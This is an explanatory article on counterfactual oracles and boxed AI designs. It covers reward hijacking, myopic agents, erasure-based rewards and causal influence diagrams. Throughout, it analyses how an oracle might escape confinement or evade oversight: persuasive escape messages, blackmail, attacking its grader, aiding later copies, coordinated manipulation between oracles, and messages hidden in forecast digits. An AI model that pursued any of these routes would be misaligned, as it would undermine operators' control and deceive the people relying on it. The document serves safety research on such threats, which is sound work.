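# Counterfactual oracles and sealed rooms: limiting an AI's influence through its operator

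## Why an AI that only answers questions can still be dangerous

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. The operator is the person who asks it questions, reads its answers and may act on them. An oracle has no robot arm or internet connection, so it can affect the world only through the operator. Researchers have proposed oracles as a way to get useful work from a system that might be far more capable than its users and whose goals nobody has been able to verify. Isolating an AI in this way is called confinement, or boxing, and it fails if the AI escapes. An AI escapes if it gains any influence beyond its permitted answers, including by persuading someone to let it out.

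The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle", according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place. The philosopher David Chalmers described ideal confinement as a "leakproof" singularity, in which a superintelligent AI is kept in a virtual world that nothing leaves. He argued that this is unattainable because an AI that people can observe already affects them to some degree. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed the methods available at the time for controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design.

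Boxing is still useful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to that review, notes that a box takes away the means of physical escape, such as access to factories. It also argues that people could agree more easily on what makes an oracle safe. Libertarians, nationalists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, and would disagree about what a safe one is, but all of them could accept that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. This shows only that a safe oracle is easier to describe, not that it is easier to build. Even "stays in the box" is hard to write down as a rule, since waste heat may leave the machine but a laser beam may not, and slightly modified copies of the program have to count as the oracle too.

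Even if the engineers solve all of that and the box is perfect, the answers still come out, because they are the reason for building an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways in which answers alone might get an AI released. It could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail the people in charge, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. An oracle might also hand over a valuable technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. A very capable system might be able to do these things, but that doesn't explain why an AI built to answer questions would do them. The usual explanation is that the AI is trying to get more reward.

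### Reward hijacking and instrumental convergence

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a number, the reward, after its actions and adjusting it to choose actions that bring more reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) breaks the plan for using such an agent into three steps. The designers build a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do.

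For a very capable agent, the plan fails at the last step, delivering the reward. Reward has to reach the agent by some physical route, such as a person pressing a key or a computer storing a number. An agent that controlled the key or the computer, and could stop anyone from taking them back, could collect the maximum reward for the rest of its existence, which is at least as much as it could get by doing honest work. Researchers call this reward hijacking. It doesn't require a malfunction or any hostility towards people, who matter to the agent only because they might interfere.

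*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) illustrates the point with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed earlier. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. One hypothesis is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This is true, so AIXI will probably come to consider it the most likely hypothesis. If there is then a plan that would give it control of the key, AIXI will find it and carry it out. AIXI would need far more computation than anyone could supply, so the example describes an ideal reward maximiser and is not a forecast about any particular product.

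The safety researcher Victoria Krakovna has compiled a list of many real programs that scored well in ways their designers never intended. Careless specification might explain each case, but Cohen and colleagues argue that even careful designers could not close every loophole if an agent were able to take power over the reward process itself.

The concern about reward hijacking draws on a broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. According to this thesis, agents with very different goals are likely to seek power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. An oracle that maximised the accuracy of its forecasts would fit the thesis quite well, since it could improve them by acquiring more computers or by making the world easier to predict.

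All of this applies to an agent that selects actions by the reward it expects, and whether a trained system fits that description is open to dispute. A system in use often has frozen parameters and receives no reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, accept that the reward of such a system is a kind of fiction. They still model it as a reward maximiser because it goes on acting as if it were maximising the reward from its training, so the model helps to predict its behaviour. They also grant that this model leaves little room for the mistakes of an imperfect reasoner. The designs in this literature share the assumption and its limits. They aim to make an ideal reward maximiser safe, in the hope that the result carries over to less ideal systems.

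### The naive oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the worry into a small decision problem, a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the reward that follows. The process begins just after the operator has asked a question. The oracle then chooses one output from the set

$$\{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}.$$

The outputs $o_1$ to $o_n$ are ordinary answers, each of which ends the session and earns less than the maximum reward. The output $e$ is also a text answer, but it eventually results in the oracle's release and, by assumption, earns the maximum possible reward. So $R(e) > R(o_k)$ for every $k$, and an oracle that maximises reward and can recognise $e$ chooses $e$.

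A better box would not change this result, because the oracle escapes by getting a person to let it out. The model already assumes a perfect box, since the oracle can do nothing except choose an output. Stronger walls or a safer operating system would only remove actions that the model never included.

This argument depends on two assumptions, that some output like $e$ exists and that it earns the oracle the highest reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke make both deliberately. Nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become or when, how easily a person can be manipulated through answers alone, or what precautions operators would take. In informal role-play, people playing the AI have persuaded their keepers to let them out. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has escape as its goal, reasoning that a design that works in the hardest case will also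 work in easier ones.

This is a sensible way to test a design but a poor way to estimate risk. The model cannot give the probability that a real oracle would escape, because it assumes from the start that escape is an available action. A weak oracle might never find $e$, even with $e$ on its menu. The model also leaves out harm that needs no escape, such as an operator using accurate answers for destructive ends. It does provide a clear standard, since a proposed oracle passes only if $e$ is missing from the menu or no longer brings the oracle more reward.

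### Episodes and myopic agents

Reward hijacking often looks attractive only over a long horizon, which suggests shortening the horizon. An episode is one bounded session, after which the AI's reward for that session can no longer change. A myopic agent is one that chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, episode $i$ has $m$ timesteps, and at timestep $j$ the agent receives a reward $r_{(i,j)}$ between 0 and 1. At the start of the episode a myopic agent looks for the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

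$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}.$$

Rewards from episode $i+1$ onwards do not appear in the sum, so the agent gives up nothing now for the sake of later sessions.

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per timestep, while a takeover earns nothing for the first 100 timesteps and 1 per timestep after that. Over 1,000 timesteps, honest work earns 700 and the takeover earns 900, so an agent with a long horizon prefers the takeover. In an episode of 50 timesteps, honest work earns 35 and the takeover earns nothing, because the episode ends before the takeover produces any reward.

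But myopia alone is not enough. If the takeover needed only 10 timesteps, it would yield a reward of 40 within the same episode, again more than honest work. The naive oracle is in this position, since it faces a single question and $e$ yields its reward before the session closes. A short horizon protects the operator only if the AI's influence over the outside world is guaranteed to come too late to affect its reward. Getting that guarantee depends largely on what causes what, which researchers track with diagrams.

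### Reading a causal diagram

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Intervening on a variable can affect only the variables reached by following the arrows from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard example in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm makes a security company call. Setting off the alarm by hand changes whether the company calls, but not whether there is a burglar in the house.

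A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with two special kinds of node: decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about students' test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect the results. Illness among the students also affects attendance. The lecturer would gain from controlling illness but has no way to do so. An agent has an incentive to control a variable when doing so is both possible and useful, as it is with attendance.

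The formal definition compares two quantities. Let $U$ be the agent's utility under its best policy. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if the variable $X$ took the value it would have under some other decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. If the expected values of $U$ and $U_{X_d}$ differ for every optimal policy, then the agent's influence over $X$ matters to its utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive, and prove that for a single decision $D$ a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

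$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

Here, "allows" means that some choice of numbers for the diagram would create the incentive. This is true whenever there is such a path, but the diagram alone cannot show whether the real numbers create the incentive or how strong it is. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create it.

Their example of a content recommender shows how a designer might use the test. The system chooses posts, which change the user's opinions and so affect how often the user clicks. If clicks are the reward, a path runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, and the system may have an incentive to make the user more excitable. The designer can instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, though the choice of posts still affects the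 reward.

An oracle has the same problem whenever its reward depends on events that come after its answer, because the answer can then affect the reward by changing the world. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, contrast this with ordinary supervised learning. There, people fix the correct labels independently of the system's answers, so the system cannot improve its score by changing what the right answer is.

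Cutting a path in the diagram has limits as a safety measure. The definition does not cover side effects, so an answer can still mislead an operator or move a market even when the oracle gains nothing by it. The diagram also has to be correct. Even a correct diagram describes the actual situation, while an agent acts on its learned model of that situation, so Cohen and colleagues warn that a reassuring diagram does not by itself show that the agent will behave safely.

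### Two strategies

The naive oracle chooses $e$ because $e$ is available and earns the highest reward, so a designer can either limit what the oracle can output or remove its incentive to choose $e$. These strategies correspond roughly to what the older oracle literature called capability control and motivational control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* already mentions the possibility of making an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people.

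The low-bandwidth oracle follows the first strategy: it must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance, and the designers try to keep anything like $e$ off the list. The counterfactual oracle follows the second. It can give any answer, including $e$, but it earns reward only on the random occasions when no person sees the answer and a machine scores it. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the sealed-room agent of Cohen and colleagues, combines the two. Walls keep information inside while the agent and its operator are shut in together, and the episode ends before the door opens, so any power the agent gains outside comes too late to increase its reward. Narrowing the channel depends on people judging correctly which messages are harmless, while removing the reason to send harmful ones depends on the reward working exactly as the designers intended, including in the agent's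 own model of it.

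## The counterfactual oracle: reward only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the observation that an oracle would have no reason to manipulate anyone if nobody ever read its answers. If the system switches the oracle off after each answer, before anyone reads the answer, nothing readers do later can affect its reward, so it gains nothing by influencing them. But such an oracle would also get the same reward for nonsense as for a careful forecast, which would make it useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore base the reward on a small random share of answers that stay hidden.

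### One question, step by step

Suppose an operator asks an oracle what a company's share price will be in three months. Call the price $F$ and the oracle's answer $o$. After the oracle commits to $o$, a random draw decides whether an erasure event, $E$, occurs.

Usually the answer is not hidden from the operator. In that case the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, which ends the episode, and the operator reads the answer $o$ only afterwards. The operator may then trade on the answer, publish it or act on it with disastrous results, but the oracle's reward can no longer change.

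If the draw produces an erasure event, no person ever sees $o$. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, takes the actual price from a source the designers chose beforehand, and scores the oracle's accuracy. Then the episode ends.

Let $I_E$ equal 1 if an erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S(F,o)$ be the score. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o).$$

The oracle must not be able to predict or influence the draw. If it could tell which answers people would read, it would have no reason to make those answers good, since they earn 0.

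### Why the best answer is an honest forecast

Not every plausible way of scoring a forecast rewards honesty about the expected price. Penalising the absolute distance between forecast and price, for instance, favours the median. A proper scoring rule is one under which the best expected score comes from reporting one's true expectation. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard recipe for making one: take any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$ (one whose graph always curves upwards) and set

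$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o).$$

Geometrically, the score is the height at $F$ of the line tangent to the curve $g$ at $o$. Because the tangent is a straight line, the expected score is its height at $\mu$, the mean of $F$. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score equals $g(\mu)$ when $o=\mu$ and is lower for every other answer.

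With $g(o)=o^2$, the score is $F^2-(F-o)^2$. An oracle with no influence over $F$ cannot change the first term, so it does best by minimising the squared error. If the price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, answering 50 gives an expected squared error of 100, while answering 60 gives 200.

Since the oracle earns a score only in erasure events, its expected reward for an answer $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(R\mid o) = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big(S(F,o)\mid E\big).$$

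The probability $P(E)$ multiplies the score of every answer by the same positive number, so it has no effect on which answer is best, however small it is. And because nobody reads $o$ in an erasure event, $o$ has no effect on the price, which means that $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$. The best answer is therefore

$$o^{*} = \mathbb{E}(F\mid E),$$

the expected price given that nobody learns the forecast. The name "counterfactual" comes from the fact that, most of the time, somebody does.

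The escape output $e$ from the naive model no longer gives the oracle an advantage. The oracle has to choose its output before the draw. If no erasure follows, the operator reads $e$ and may well let the oracle out, but the reward is already fixed at 0. If an erasure follows, nobody reads $e$, and the machine scores it like any other bad forecast. The message would still persuade anyone who read it, because the design removes only the reason to choose it, and only for a myopic oracle.

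Everitt and colleagues make the same argument with causal influence diagrams. A coin flip breaks the path from answer to world to reward in one of two places. In what they call read mode, the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The system can influence events in read mode but has an incentive to do so only in reward mode.

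### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a question whose answer changes once people hear the forecast. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its only input was which company the question concerned. In an erasure event, when nobody read the forecast, company $i$ made a profit of $26-i$, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When people read the forecast, it influenced investors and consumers, and the company made 70% of $26-i$ plus 60% of the network's prediction.

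Take the company with an unread profit of 6. The trained network answers 6, since that is the correct answer whenever it receives a score. Once people read the answer, the actual profit is

$$0.7\times 6 + 0.6\times 6 = 7.8.$$

A forecast that stays correct after publication must satisfy $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$, which gives $x = 10.5$. So an operator who takes the network's 6 as a prediction of what will happen will be wrong, and so will one who corrects it to 7.8 and publishes the correction.

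The published error curves show the same split. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the mean squared error against the number of erased episodes, because the network learned only from those. The error went to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for forecasts that people read. When people read the forecast, a perfectly trained network is off by 30% of the profit the company would have made if nobody had read it. If all the companies come up equally often, its mean squared error on read forecasts should therefore be about 19.

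This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about manipulation, because the network only takes a company's number and outputs a profit. It cannot plan, and none of its outputs would release it. A later simulation by Armstrong included a way to cheat. The program had to predict a number that depended partly on its own published prediction, and one rare prediction, 2.5, subverted the set-up and earned a perfect score. A program that tried all 101 available answers and then repeated the best one settled on 2.5. The counterfactual version, with a one-in-ten chance of erasure on each turn, settled on about 1, the average outcome when nobody saw a prediction. The comparison is a little unfair, because the counterfactual program averaged the outcomes of past erasures and never searched. But a searching program rewarded only after erasures would have gained nothing from 2.5 either, since the trick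 works only when the prediction is published.

### Which questions fit

The operator can ask only about things that a machine can measure when nobody has seen the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and the grader receives the result. The outcome must also be known, or at least possible to estimate, before the episode ends.

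Within those limits, the format is fairly flexible. The operator can ask many questions at once and reward the oracle with the sum of the scores. The oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability, in which case the designers choose a $g$ that is both increasing and convex. Reporting an honest probability $p$ then earns an expected score of $g(p)$, so the oracle does best by naming the outcome with the largest $p$.

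In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. In his own example, funders must choose which of a million AI safety projects to support. They commit to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and comparing the results. The oracle names the team that it predicts will beat others most consistently. An ideal reward maximiser could answer this, but a system that learns from its scores would learn very little, because a random pair would include the named team only about twice in a million erasures.

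Wei Dai, whose entries won the prize for counterfactual oracles, suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum in some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. A machine would score the answer by its similarity to the real posts. Readers would get work that would otherwise have taken people months. Another entry had the oracle answer questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and earn the points its predictions would have won there. There was also a proposal to predict future newspapers, partly for early warning of disasters, with the caveat that the oracle could not foresee any disaster bad enough to destroy it or its grader, because it would never receive a score in that future.

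The usefulness of an answer about an unread forecast depends on the question. For tomorrow's weather, it makes no practical difference who reads the forecast. For warnings, the counterfactual answer is better because, as Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, people who ask about future risks hope that their response will make the prediction false. The difficulty arises with cases like the 26 companies. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads it" is false, and knew when asking that it would be. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader isn't in. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, even though several different answers may then each come true because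 people read them. The objection concerns usefulness more than safety, and an operator who remembers that the number assumes nobody reads it can still use it as a baseline.

### What rare erasures cost

The size of $P(E)$ doesn't affect the best answer, so a designer could make it tiny and operators would rarely lose an answer, but the oracle would learn slowly. If erasure events occur 1% of the time, collecting 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions. At 10% it takes about 100,000, but the operators then go without a tenth of the answers they asked for. The error curves from the company experiment don't show this slowdown, because their horizontal axis counts only erased episodes.

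The operator also has duties after an erasure. The hospital has to run its trial and the funders have to support their two random teams, even if they would prefer not to. They also cannot ask another oracle the same question, because this would change the world that the hidden answer is about.

The formal design gives the oracle a reward of 0 for every answer that is read, whereas the company network received no feedback in those cases. An ideal reward maximiser would behave the same way under either arrangement, but a program that learns by trial and error might not. Many zeros, given to good and bad answers alike, could outweigh the occasional informative score. Skipping the learning step whenever an answer is read avoids this problem.

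### Other versions of the idea

In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, a diagram with two versions of the world: the actual one, in which people read the answer, and a counterfactual one, in which they do not. The reward depends only on the counterfactual version, so no arrow leads to it from the actual world and the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The diagram shows what the oracle maximises but not how to measure a reward in a world that didn't happen. Random erasure solves this problem because the counterfactual world actually happens whenever an answer is erased unread.

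Armstrong later showed that the design doesn't need a reward, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor would work. Such a program receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. In Armstrong's version, a special marker is added to the record whenever an erasure event occurs, and the program always predicts what would come next if the marker had just appeared. Comparing this prediction with an ordinary one gives a rough measure of how much publishing the prediction would change the outcome, like the gap between 6 and 10.5 in the company example.

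Holtman avoids losing any answers by moving the erasures into the oracle's planning. The oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen. It then uses an altered copy of the model, in which people always see a blank screen, to find the answer that would score best there, and displays that answer in the real world. But real people now never see a blank screen, so the oracle has no record of how the world develops when they do. Erasing some real answers would provide that record, and Holtman interprets such erasures as a kind of exploration. The oracle might also get evidence without erasing answers, from occasions when people read an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would have.

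*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes a later version of the counterfactual oracle in its proposal for Scientist AI, a purely predictive system. Users would ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. If this assumption is inconsistent with the training data, however, the conditional probability is undefined and any number could pass as correct. To manage that risk, a second copy of the system can judge whether showing people the answer might cause harm, without altering the answer. Actually erasing some answers wastes them, but it largely avoids the problem of undefined probabilities because "nobody reads this" is then sometimes true, and the oracle can learn from what followed.

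Christiano arrived at a similar mechanism while considering how to supervise machines that make more decisions than people can review. His Arbital article *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. With a small probability, 0.001% in the example, the coin comes up heads and the machine consults a person, who may take hours to reply. Otherwise it consults nobody. In both cases it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. At that rate, the machine would have to make about a billion decisions to collect 10,000 human judgements. The scheme therefore needs either a predictor that can learn people's wishes from other evidence, or a large number of similar machines that share their data.

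Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* relates this to ordinary machine learning. Engineers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it, and it may fail because the new cases differ from the training examples. Christiano proposes to keep labelling a random subset of the real cases, chosen only after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that train it and the cases that don't.

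According to Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the counterfactual oracle is, in machine-learning terms, just a supervised learner that continues to learn while in use. An "erasure" means that the current episode has become a training example. People may look at the question to produce the correct label, but the oracle's output has to stay isolated until the machine compares it with that label.

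This interpretation makes the design look much less exotic. It also shows that random selection ensures the oracle gives the same kind of answers in hidden and read episodes, but not that the answers are equally accurate in both. The company network answered 6 whether or not anyone was going to read the answer, and it was right in one case and off by 1.8 in the other.

### Could the oracle attack its grader?

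The safety argument requires a grader that the oracle cannot manipulate, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the safety researcher Alex Turner thought this was too much to assume. The grader is a physical system that takes in the oracle's output, so the two are not causally independent. Trying to make the grader very hard to attack recreates the boxing problem, with a capable system still looking for ways to do harm. People could not easily catch such an attack because they have committed not to look at the hidden answers.

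Wei Dai replied that the grader could be extremely simple: it could keep the output in a memory buffer, do almost nothing to it, and eventually compute its distance from a label that came from elsewhere. Such a grader should be much harder to attack than a human reader. The reply is fairly convincing for share prices, where the grader only subtracts one number from another, but less so for more ambitious questions. To compare predicted forum posts with real ones, the grader would need a trained language model or something like it, and Wei Dai conceded in the contest entry that the oracle might write text that attacks this model. The fallback was a simpler measure of similarity, which would presumably be worse at measuring whether the posts were any good.

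Christiano argued in reply that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting them step by step to reduce their error, would not optimise for hacking the grader. An oracle that seized its grader would stop receiving corrections, but so would a system that tampered with its training in any other way. He therefore regarded the danger as a problem of inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue the objective its training was supposed to instil.

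Wei Dai at first agreed that solving inner alignment would answer Turner's objection, but then found the task harder than expected. One oracle might minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, while another might minimise the number that the grader records. The two behave identically as long as no attack happens, so designers cannot tell them apart by their scores. Even the first type could reduce the true distance by breaking out and changing the label. Designers would need an oracle that acts as if it had no influence over the label even when it does, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". A simple grader makes an attack harder, but whether the oracle would attempt one depends on what training has produced.

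### Harmful messages by accident

A new oracle has not yet learned which outputs earn a good score, and at an erasure rate of 1%, people would read 99% of its early attempts. Some readers of Armstrong's proposal worried that the oracle might stumble on an escape message during this period. Giving zero reward for answers that people read doesn't protect against this, because the oracle isn't choosing the message to earn reward.

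The risk from an oracle that produces random text is negligible. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, the chance of producing a particular 100-character message is about 1 in $10^{143}$, so the risk would remain tiny even if an astronomical number of different messages could cause harm. An oracle that can output only a number between 0 and 100 is even less likely to cause harm by accident. The operators can also hide every answer at first and start reading only once the error is low, with occasional erasures after that to keep the oracle up to date. They have to wait for the outcomes, but this way nobody reads the answers the oracle gives while it is least accurate.

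The reassuring arithmetic doesn't apply to an oracle that has already learned from human writing. Its output is fluent from the start, and the text it imitates includes a lot of persuasion. Suppose it produces a harmful message once in every 100,000 answers, for reasons unrelated to reward. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 hidden answers would include no such message, so training would probably never penalise it. The 990,000 answers that people read over the same period would include about ten harmful messages.

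## Repeated questions, several oracles and what training leaves open

When an erasure hides an answer, the operator still wants it, so the obvious step is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because people who read a second oracle's answer to the same question spoil the first oracle's forecast, even though that forecast stays hidden.

### Why nobody may ask an erased question again

The two oracles give answers $o_1$ and $o_2$, and their erasure events are $E_1$ and $E_2$. The first oracle earns a score only when $E_1$ occurs, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1)$. The operator wants $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,E_2)$, the expected outcome when people read neither answer. If operators always ask again after an erasure, these values differ, because $E_1$ then implies that a second answer is coming and that people will probably read it.

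Take the company with an unread profit of 6, which makes $4.2+0.6x$ once people read a forecast of $x$. Suppose the operators ask a second oracle after an erasure, and read its answer 99% of the time. The second oracle earns a score only if its own answer is hidden too, in which case nobody has read anything, so it answers 6. When people read that 6, the profit is 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

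$$0.99\times 7.8 + 0.01\times 6 = 7.782.$$

If the operators allow a second re-ask, the first answer rises to about 8.9. If they keep asking until they can read an answer, there is no last oracle to answer 6. Somebody always reads a forecast eventually, so every oracle answers 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the erasures were meant to avoid.

A reader of the proposal suggested telling the oracle to assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very odd world. With a 1% erasure rate, five erasures in a row happen once in ten billion attempts, and an operator who had just lost five answers might behave strangely. All the oracle's answers would depend on what that frustrated operator did next. Armstrong preferred instead to reduce how often people re-asked questions.

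This may be hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to reword a question or split it into parts and ask again. A different question can also reveal what was erased. An operator who loses a profit forecast and then gets an answer about the company's dividend has learned much of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

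The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rule if different organisations own the oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other one. If both were forecasting the company above, and investors followed whichever forecast they could see, each would answer close to $4.2+0.6x$, where $x$ is the other's forecast. Both would end up near 10.5. A shared random draw that hid both answers at once would fix this, but rival companies would have to know about each other's oracles and agree to the shared draw.

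### When an oracle cares about its later copies

The oracles discussed so far only make honest forecasts of a world that contains other forecasts. A worse problem arises if an oracle cares about reward beyond its own episode. The operators shut it down before they read its answer, but they will probably start a nearly identical copy for the next question. An oracle that values the copy's reward has a reason to help the copy escape.

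Rare erasures strengthen this temptation because they leave the oracle with very little reward to lose, though they do no harm when the oracle is myopic. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, erasures occur 1% of the time, and the operators plan to ask 1,000 more questions. An honest answer to the current question has an expected reward of at most 0.01, and honest answers to all the later ones at most 10. If an escape message worked, an AI in control of the rewards could give the oracle the full 1,000. People read the message 99% of the time, so it is worth sending if its chance of persuading a reader is better than about one in 100,000.

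The counterfactual reward therefore needs a myopic oracle, but a myopic oracle may still help its copies, depending on its decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its own action causes, so in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a calculation that the copy is also running, so it cooperates and expects the copy to do the same.

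A myopic oracle of the second kind gains nothing after its episode ends, but it can reason about the oracles that came before it. If they all follow the policy of writing escape messages, an earlier message may already have produced an AI that is ready to reward the current oracle. Writing such a message is evidence that this happened, since earlier copies probably reasoned the same way, but it doesn't cause it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that this reasoning can cancel the protection that myopia was supposed to give.

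### Two oracles that never communicate

In 2019 Armstrong described how two counterfactual oracles could cooperate against their operators without exchanging messages. Each can give an honest answer, or a manipulative one that gets its readers to build a new, hostile AI. The two erasure draws are independent, so when one answer is hidden, people usually read the other. If they read a manipulative answer and build the AI, it can reward the oracle whose answer is hidden. It can do this without opening the box, by controlling the share price, or whatever the question was about, so that the hidden manipulative answer turns out to be correct.

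Some invented numbers show the structure. Both erasure rates are 1%. An honest forecast scores 0.8 in an ordinary world and 0 if the hostile AI controls the outcome. A manipulative answer scores 1 if that AI makes it come true and 0 otherwise. These are the first oracle's expected scores when its own answer is erased:

| | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | 0.8 | 0.008 |
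| First oracle manipulates | 0 | 0.99 |

If two causal oracles expect honesty from each other, both stay honest, because honesty yields a reward of 0.8 and manipulation yields 0. Two oracles that treat their choice as shared compare only the 0.8 from both being honest with the 0.99 from both manipulating, so both manipulate. Each raises the other's reward by manipulating in a world where its own reward is not at stake.

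Making sure that one's own oracle is causal doesn't rule out manipulation. If someone else builds a second oracle that is committed to manipulating, and the first can work this out from the second's code, the first compares 0.008 with 0.99 and manipulates as well, by purely causal reasoning. Building only one oracle isn't enough either if that oracle is unsure whether there are others, because it could design an AI that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same. The manipulative content might sit in the last digits of a forecast, where it would barely reduce accuracy, so a forecast with few digits has less room for it.

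Armstrong's remedy is an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first supposes that it will give a default answer, such as a blank, and works out how everything else, including any copy of itself, would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and picks its best answer. In the table, the second oracle gains nothing by manipulating if the first returns a blank. The first oracle therefore predicts that the second will be honest, and answers honestly too.

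Armstrong himself pointed out a gap in this remedy. If the second oracle would manipulate no matter what the first one did, the two-stage oracle still manipulates in response. Other oracles therefore have a reason to pretend they are committed to manipulating, and the two-stage oracle has to recognise when they are pretending. It would also design a successor without the two-stage rule if it could, because the rule makes it do badly in many ordinary situations. It also has to know which oracle it is. One reader objected that a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle's surroundings, and that nothing in the oracle's input would mark the real box as the one that counts. Armstrong suggested giving zero probability to such simulations. The reader replied that stating this in the question would not make an ordinary trained network believe it.

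Another reader thought that the problem might not require any decision theory. In this reader's example, two programs only simulate the future, and each leaves itself out of its simulation. One predicts share prices and the other predicts crop yields. If the predicted prices happened to encode a hostile AI, people might build it, and it could then manage world agriculture so that the crop yields encoded it too. Each prediction would be correct given the other. The example shows that such a pair of predictions is consistent, but not that any real simulator would arrive at it.

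### Messages from an AI that doesn't exist yet

A commenter on LessWrong raised another possibility, which Armstrong also analysed in 2019. Suppose an oracle forecasts the value of $F$ two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over tomorrow whatever the oracle answers. In an erasure event no person reads the stored forecast, but the AI can read it and controls $F$. The AI could choose to make the forecast come true only if the forecast contains a message that would have led human readers to build the AI sooner.

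The derivation of the honest answer assumed that $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, because nobody reads $o$ after an erasure. Here a future AI does read it and acts on it, so the equation fails. The oracle needs only causal reasoning to see that it benefits from sending the message. As Wei Dai noted, it is the future AI that must reason unusually. It has to accept a loss in the world where the answer was erased so that it benefits in the world where people read the answer, which from its point of view never happened. Decision theorists call this problem counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would accept the loss.

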